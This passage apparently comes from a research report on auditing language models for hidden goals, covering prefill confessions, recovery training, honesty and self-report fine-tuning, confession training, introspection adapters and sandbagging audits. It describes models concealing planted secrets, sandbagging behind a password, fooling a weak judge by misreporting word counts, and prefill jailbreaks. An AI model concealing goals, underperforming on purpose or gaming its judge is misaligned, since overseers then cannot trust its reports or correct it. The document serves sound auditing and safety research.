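An outside auditor can take all these precautions and still not know which pair of rates to use, because that depends on the model's training. AuditBench shows how much training can matter. It compared four groups of models with the same base model and the same planted behaviours, two trained on documents and two on conversations. The auditing agent used the same tool on all of them, in which a helper model wrote batches of plain passages for the target model to continue. The agent found the planted behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two groups trained on documents. The average over all four groups was 58.0%, which implies about 31% for the models trained on conversations.

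To interpret a prefill audit, the auditor needs to know:

- **Prefilled text in training.** Did the developer train the model to abandon text in its own turn? If so, how long were the prefixes, were they all harmful, and did the data include harmless prefills that the model should continue?
- **Questions about the model itself.** Did training reward or penalise what the model says about its goals, its training or its instructions? Did any of those examples contain a prefill?
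- **Measured side effects.** How often did the model abandon harmless prefills before and after this training, and over how many distinct prompts?
- **Rates from planted secrets.** If the developer planted a secret in a copy of the model and put it through the same safety training, what were its disclosure and false disclosure rates?
- **Software around the model.** Can a filter, a probe or the API stop or change a prefilled reply before the auditor sees it?

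The rates from planted secrets are the most useful item because the auditor can use them directly in the probability formulas. The other items help the auditor judge whether those rates apply. A developer may not want to publish its training prefixes, since attackers could look for gaps in them, but it can share them with an auditor in confidence.

The auditor should check these statements where possible. If a developer reports no training against prefills but the model abandons half of all harmless ones, the report leaves that rate unexplained. The disclosure should also name the exact version of the model. Further fine-tuning can remove prefill resistance quickly, or add it, so rates measured on one version may be wrong for the next.

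## Ways for a developer to keep both properties

Knowing how a developer trained a model helps an auditor interpret a weak result but doesn't strengthen it. A developer can also try to make a model resist attackers' prefills while letting auditors find out what it conceals. The developer can put the defence outside the model's parameters, let auditors test an earlier version, teach the model which prefills to continue, train it to disclose without a prefill, or rely on audits that don't need a confession.

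### Keeping the defence outside the model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop accepting prefills from the public. Attackers then can't write the start of a reply, but an auditor the company trusts can still prefill the same model. This defence doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't change how the model responds to a prefilled confession.

Anthropic did this starting with Claude 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its guide for software developers, *Prompting best practices*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and lists no later exceptions. Anthropic has called prefilling a significant route for misuse, but the guide's stated reason for the change is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary.

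OpenAI's API did not accept prefilled responses when Li and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, while DeepSeek offers them as a beta feature. A developer that wants to keep prefills for ordinary customers can run a filter, or a method such as Any-Depth Alignment, alongside the model and switch that protection off for auditors.

Either way, auditors need access that the public lacks. Anthropic's auditing agent prefilled Claude Opus 4.6's replies even though the public API no longer allowed it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* mention one special arrangement for outsiders, which let researchers request continued access to Claude Opus 4.1 through the External Researcher Access Program when the company retired the model in August 2026. But Opus 4.1 already accepted prefills, and the notice doesn't cover prefilling on newer models. Special access also creates a risk, because anyone who steals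 an auditor's credentials can use prefill attacks.

Auditors without special access still have some substitutes. Anthropic recommends structured outputs for forcing a reply into a fixed format, and an auditor could use them to require a field for hidden goals, although the model can write "none" in it. The API also still accepts complete assistant messages earlier in the conversation, whether or not the model wrote them, so both auditors and attackers can invent them. In tests by Li and colleagues, however, invented admissions in complete messages worked less well than unfinished ones on Claude Sonnet 4 and did not work at all on GPT-4.1.

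Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* describes a check that restricts this slightly. If a caller sends back blocks of Claude's reasoning after changing the earlier messages, the API returns an error or, if the caller chooses, drops the reasoning and answers without it. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since August 31, 2026 on four other recent models. Anthropic introduced it to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models, not to stop jailbreaks.

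Callers can still add text that Claude didn't write. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the technical guide to the same check, lets them add a turn from another company's model to the end of a conversation as ordinary text without invalidating Claude's earlier reasoning. The added turn might stand out because it has no reasoning block from Claude. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, it often cited unusual structure as a sign of tampering. They recommend that teams evaluating frontier models before release measure and control for this kind of awareness.

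This option isn't available for open-weight models. It also stops helping auditors if the developer adds recovery training as a second line of defence, or if ordinary post-training makes the model resistant to prefills. An auditor can check for this resistance by switching off all the outside defences and prefilling harmless opinions. If the model abandons many of these opinions, the resistance is in the parameters and special access won't remove it.

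### Auditing the model from before recovery training

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. If recovery training makes a model abandon prefilled confessions, the developer can give auditors the last checkpoint from before that training. If the model is open-weight, the developer has to keep this checkpoint private, or attackers will use it too.

An earlier checkpoint can reveal what a later one hides. Anthropic gave a model a secret aim, which the model admitted freely until concealment training taught it not to. But that training directly targeted confessions, so auditing an earlier checkpoint would probably help less after training against jailbreaks.

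The auditor would also be testing a model that nobody is going to use. The deployed model may have picked up a goal during the later training, and the earlier checkpoint can't reveal a goal it doesn't have. How much this matters depends on s, the share of hidden goals that were already present at the checkpoint. With d for the disclosure rate and f for the false disclosure rate,

P(silence at the checkpoint | goal in the deployed model) = s × (1 − d) + (1 − s) × (1 − f)

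The earlier illustrative example assumed a 10% starting probability of a hidden goal and, without recovery training, confession rates of 90% for models with such a goal and 5% for models without one. If the checkpoint from before recovery training doesn't confess, the probability that the deployed model has a hidden goal falls to 1.2% if every such goal was present at the checkpoint, 3.1% if 80% were, and 5.8% if half were. In the pessimistic case where recovery training cuts the confession rates to 10% and 2%, the lack of a confession from the deployed model lowers the probability only to 9.3%. The earlier checkpoint is then the better one to audit unless fewer than about one in eleven hidden goals formed before it. If recovery training turns out not to change the confession rates, auditing the deployed model is at least as informative.

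An earlier checkpoint can also mislead the auditor by revealing a goal that later training has removed. The auditor therefore has to check any goal it reveals against the deployed model's behaviour.

The arrangement is cheapest when recovery training is a short, separate stage at the end, as it was for Qi and colleagues. If a developer mixes recovery examples into all of its safety training, every safety-trained checkpoint will have been trained on them too. The developer would then have to train a second model without them, which could be expensive.

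An auditor with permission to fine-tune might instead use a copy of the deployed model. A little harmless fine-tuning removed most of the effect of a Gemma model's recovery training, so the auditor could weaken the copy's resistance in the same way and then try prefilled confessions on it. The copy would still have any goals the model acquired late in training.

This works only if the fine-tuning leaves the secret in place. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) suspected that models trained to lie might forget how after any further training, so as a control they fine-tuned some on code, ordinary instructions and web text. This made the models more honest, but clearly less so than training on honest answers did. Concealment therefore doesn't seem to disappear as easily as resistance to prefills did in the Gemma model, although the two experiments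 used different models and different amounts of training.

If either kind of copy acts differently from the deployed model on ordinary tasks connected with the suspected goal, a result from the copy may not apply to the deployed model, or vice versa.

### Teaching the model which openings to continue

Recovery training leaves open whether a model should abandon every unfamiliar opening or only harmful ones. A developer can settle this with examples of both:

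| What the model reads | What it learns to do |
|---|---|
| A harmful request and the start of a harmful answer | Break off and refuse |
| A question about itself and the start of a true admission | Finish the admission truthfully |
| A question about itself and the start of a false admission | Break off and correct it |
| A harmless question and the start of an unusual opinion | Continue |

For the two rows about admissions, the developer could add two terms to the loss that Qi and colleagues used:

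β × E[ −log π_θ(a>k | q, a≤k) ] + γ × E[ −log π_θ(c | q, b≤k) ]

Here q is a question about the model, a is a true admission cut after k tokens, b is the start of a false admission, and c is a correction. The constants β and γ weight the terms.

The opening "My secret is" is neither true nor false until the model completes it. A model that has a secret should complete it by revealing the secret, and a model that doesn't should deny having one, but a single model can't be in both situations. The training examples therefore have to vary facts that the model can read in the conversation. For instance, the system prompt might tell the model to promote a certain brand in one conversation but not in another. After the same opening, the model should reveal that instruction in the first conversation and deny having a secret in the second. It is uncertain whether the model would then treat goals from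 its training the same way.

Qi and colleagues included no such examples in their recovery training, but the work of Yuan and colleagues gives some reason to think they could help. Adding harmless but dangerous-sounding questions to the training data removed most needless refusals on similar questions, though it somewhat weakened the defence.

In experiments more relevant to admissions, Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to say truthfully whether its previous answer was correct. When someone else had supplied the wrong answers and the model trained only on admitting them, it later revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any task. Some of the benefit returned when a system prompt told the model to give a false answer, which made the error more like one it would have written itself.

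In another experiment, Li and colleagues used questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten tries, usually with the same wrong answer. Training the model to call the correct answers true, against its belief, mostly eliminated the gain in honesty. Training it to judge the answers by what it believed restored much of the gain. This suggests that examples of prefilled admissions should involve things the model would itself have concealed, and that the "true" admissions should match what it believes about itself. A developer can arrange this with planted secrets, but not with a goal the developer doesn't know about.

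False confessions are the main risk. A model trained to finish admissions may finish one when it has nothing to admit, and Llama 3.3 70B makes false admissions even without such training. The corrections in the third row are meant to prevent this, but too many of them may teach the model to correct every admission. Developers should track the disclosure rate and the false disclosure rate together. If both rise by the same proportion, the model has become more suggestible and its confessions are no stronger evidence than before.

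Attackers could also phrase harmful prefixes as admissions, since the model would have learned to continue those. The training data should include admissions that lead into dangerous instructions, each followed by a refusal. If attacks succeed more often with these prefixes than with ordinary harmful ones, the exception for admissions has created a vulnerability.

### Training the model to disclose when asked

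If a model answers ordinary questions truthfully, an auditor doesn't need a prefill. Training the model to resist harmful prefixes then interferes less with the audit, because there is no supplied text for the model to abandon.

#### Admitting small mistakes

Li and colleagues developed self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer from the assistant and once with a wrong one. In each conversation, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the wrong answers, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

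They then asked the model about hidden objectives on the tutoring and travel tasks that they also used to test prefills. They measured how well its answers separated the models with an objective from those without one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision, the share of admissions that were true, and recall, the share of models with a hidden objective that admitted it. The original model never admitted anything, so its average F1 score was 0. After the training, the average was 0.98, and the false positive rate was at most 1%.

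After the training, a longer interrogation recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before. On three of the four tasks, adding a decoy objective to the prompt made no difference to the trained model.

The interrogation began with a multiple-choice question and moved on to open ones, and this order mattered. When Li and colleagues removed the first question and asked more openly about a secret objective, the model more often denied having one or refused to answer. Once the model has chosen the answer that admits an objective, the admission stays in the conversation and makes further disclosure more likely. A prefilled confession has much the same effect, but here the model writes the admission itself.

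After the training, the model followed system instructions that conflicted with a user's request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues traced the drop to the model's practice in giving wrong answers. The instruction to keep the objective secret was also in the system prompt, so the model may have disclosed the objective in some cases because it had become less obedient rather than more honest. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause of the disclosures.

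A developer can avoid the drawback by training only a copy of the model for auditors to use. When Li and colleagues had the trained model answer questions about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, it detected hidden objectives almost as well but revealed fewer details, and decoys now worked against it. This method also can't help with a goal that a model acts on but can't put into words.

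#### Practising honesty about deception

Wang and colleagues generated about 10,000 system prompts that encourage deception, such as one telling a car-repair assistant to play down safety problems. In half of the training data, a user asks the model whether it has deceptive goals and the model discloses its instructions. In the other half, the model has already misled the user and admits it when questioned. None of the data concerns the secrets they later tested the models on.

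This honesty fine-tuning raised the average share of honest replies across five tests from 27% to 52%. Also prompting the model to be completely honest raised it to 65%. The best prompt contains a small prefill, a tag at the start of the reply that marks it as honest. A model that had learned to abandon unfamiliar openings might ignore the tag, so recovery training could undo some of the gain from prompting.

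Results varied widely between tests. The best combination raised honesty to about 80% or more on three of them. On Anthropic's planted-secret model, the test closest to a real audit, fine-tuning reached 36%, compared with 10% for prompting. But some of this model's replies were very detailed, listing habits such as recommending chocolate regardless of the recipe. An auditor who can check the answers could use fewer resources by taking four replies from the original model with an honesty prompt. This produced at least one honest reply about as often as the best method did with a single reply.

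In one test, Harm Pressure, an honest reply gives the right answer to a user who seems to want to hurt someone. Better honesty on this test could therefore make some prefill attacks more useful to attackers, which is a reason to give only auditors the honest version.

The order of training also matters. Wang and colleagues applied honesty fine-tuning as the last stage, and later fine-tuning can weaken the effects of recovery training. A developer that applies honesty fine-tuning last to its deployed model should measure attack success again afterwards to check whether the model's defence has weakened.

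#### A separate confession after each answer

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI trains its models to write confessions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model answers the user and then, at the system's request, writes a report on its own answer. The report lists what a good answer should have achieved, assesses whether the answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. A judge scores the report only for honesty. If the model cheated on the task, it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned, so it loses nothing by confessing.

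Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should be the easiest way to score well. Suppose a model can solve a programming task properly 10% of the time or trick the tests 50% of the time, so that tricking the tests scores higher on average. A lie in the report might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but an admission that shows exactly how the model cheated is easy to verify and should succeed more often.

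They tested this on writing tasks that fixed the number of words in each sentence, with a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever the true count was. As training went on, the judge got worse at detecting wrong counts. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

In other tests, models admitted bad behaviour more clearly after the training, but they seemed to do worse on a test in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers so that its developer will release it. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted that its answers were wrong but not that it had wanted to avoid a high score. An auditor looking for a hidden objective would need to know that motive.

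These tests also differ from an audit because Barak and colleagues chose them to provoke bad behaviour in the answer, not lies in the confession. They acknowledge that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and leave out what nobody thought to ask. An auditor could check for such gaps by asking for confessions from models that have been given a secret and trained to conceal it.

#### An add-on that describes the model

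Disclosure training can also go into a removable part. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of extra parameters that an auditor can attach to a model and take off again. They started with versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each had a known planted behaviour. For their main adapter they used six kinds of behaviour, covering 598 models, and trained it to make each model describe its own:

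L(A) = E[ −log p(y | x; M + Δ_i + A) ]

M is the original model, Δ_i is the change that planted behaviour i, and A is the adapter, the only part that training adjusts. The text x is a general question about the model's habits, and y is a true description. A second stage used DPO to make accurate descriptions more likely than invented ones.

With this adapter, the auditing agent found the hidden behaviour in 59% of audits on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that reads a model's internal state. The lead may be small, since AuditBench's latest results report 58.0% for batches of plain passages. On the replica of Anthropic's planted-secret model, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 invented reward-model errors, compared with two that the model revealed without it, but the model never stated the aim behind them.

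The adapter also works less well on behaviours that were in the model from the start. Models described two AuditBench behaviours in 22% and 26% of replies when the behaviours were added after the adapter was trained, but in only 8% and 10% when the original model already had them. A developer that suspects its main model has a hidden goal is in the second situation.

False confessions remain a problem even though the second stage penalises them. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to models that hide their abilities, 33.0% of the replies included some claim of hiding abilities, compared with 15.8% of replies from comparable models that don't hide theirs. Training a model on true and false prefilled admissions could have the same problem. Building the adapter also takes a lot of resources, because the developer first has to make hundreds of models, though using it afterwards takes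 few.

### Using audits that don't need a confession

A developer can also accept that prefilled confessions may stop working and look for evidence elsewhere. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested several methods for detecting sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

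In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and measure the models' internal states. They classified one model in five correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones. Linear probes for deception did better than reading transcripts, and one correctly pointed to a sandbagging model. But the probes also raised false alarms, because the first team had given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that interfered with the probes.

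In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned each model on one correct solution from a stronger model and looked for a sudden improvement. This training brought out the full ability of one sandbagging model. Later analysis showed it would have worked on the other sandbagging model too, but the auditors ran out of time to try it on the right task. They classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because honest models can also improve with this training. For example, one honest model gained ten percentage points on difficult science questions.

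The size of an improvement can also mislead. On the only task where the second sandbagging model underperformed, the password raised its score by 13 points, but fine-tuning raised it by about 35, so some of the gain from fine-tuning was new skill. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train on examples of the task being tested to bring out any hidden ability.

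They also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals soon fell to almost nothing, but the sandbagging models did no better on the tests and often did worse. Refusing requests and hiding abilities were evidently separate behaviors in these models, so auditors can't assume that undoing a model's safety training will also undo its concealment. The result is also mild evidence that training a model to refuse more reliably need not strengthen concealment.

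Training-based elicitation is hard to apply to hidden goals. An auditor can show a model the correct answer to a maths problem, but can't demonstrate a goal that nobody has identified. To find one, the auditor has to use behavioural tests or internal measurements. These don't depend on how a model treats a prefill, but they need more access and time, and the probes in this study show how easily harmless habits can skew the results. A method that flags models without a secret about as often as models with one isn't detecting the secret.

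### Comparing the options

The first option works best for a company that serves its model only through an API, because the company can refuse prefills from the public and still accept them from auditors. A developer of open-weight models has to put its defence in the parameters, so it has more reason to keep an earlier checkpoint, add examples of admissions or train a private copy for honesty. Developers can also combine the options. For example, auditors can use an honest copy to get an idea of what to look for, then confirm it with behavioural tests on the deployed model.

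| Option | Evidence so far | Main cost | Sign that it is failing | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence outside the model | Anthropic removed public prefills and still used them in its own audit | Outsiders depend on special access | Model abandons harmless prefills with all outside defences off | No |
| Earlier checkpoint | Anthropic's planted-secret model confessed readily before concealment training | Misses goals acquired later | Checkpoint and deployed model behave differently | Yes, if the checkpoint stays private |
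| Examples of true and false admissions | Indirect, from Yuan and colleagues and Li and colleagues | Possible false confessions and a new route for attacks | False disclosures rise, or admission-style attacks succeed more often | Yes |
| Disclosure without a prefill | Honesty rose from 27% to 52% in tests by Wang and colleagues | Side effects on the model, or the expense of a separate copy | Planted-secret models still deny their secrets, or attack success rises | Yes |
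| Audits without confessions | One demonstration restored hidden abilities in tests by Taylor and colleagues | More access and time | Models without a secret get flagged as often as those with one | Yes |
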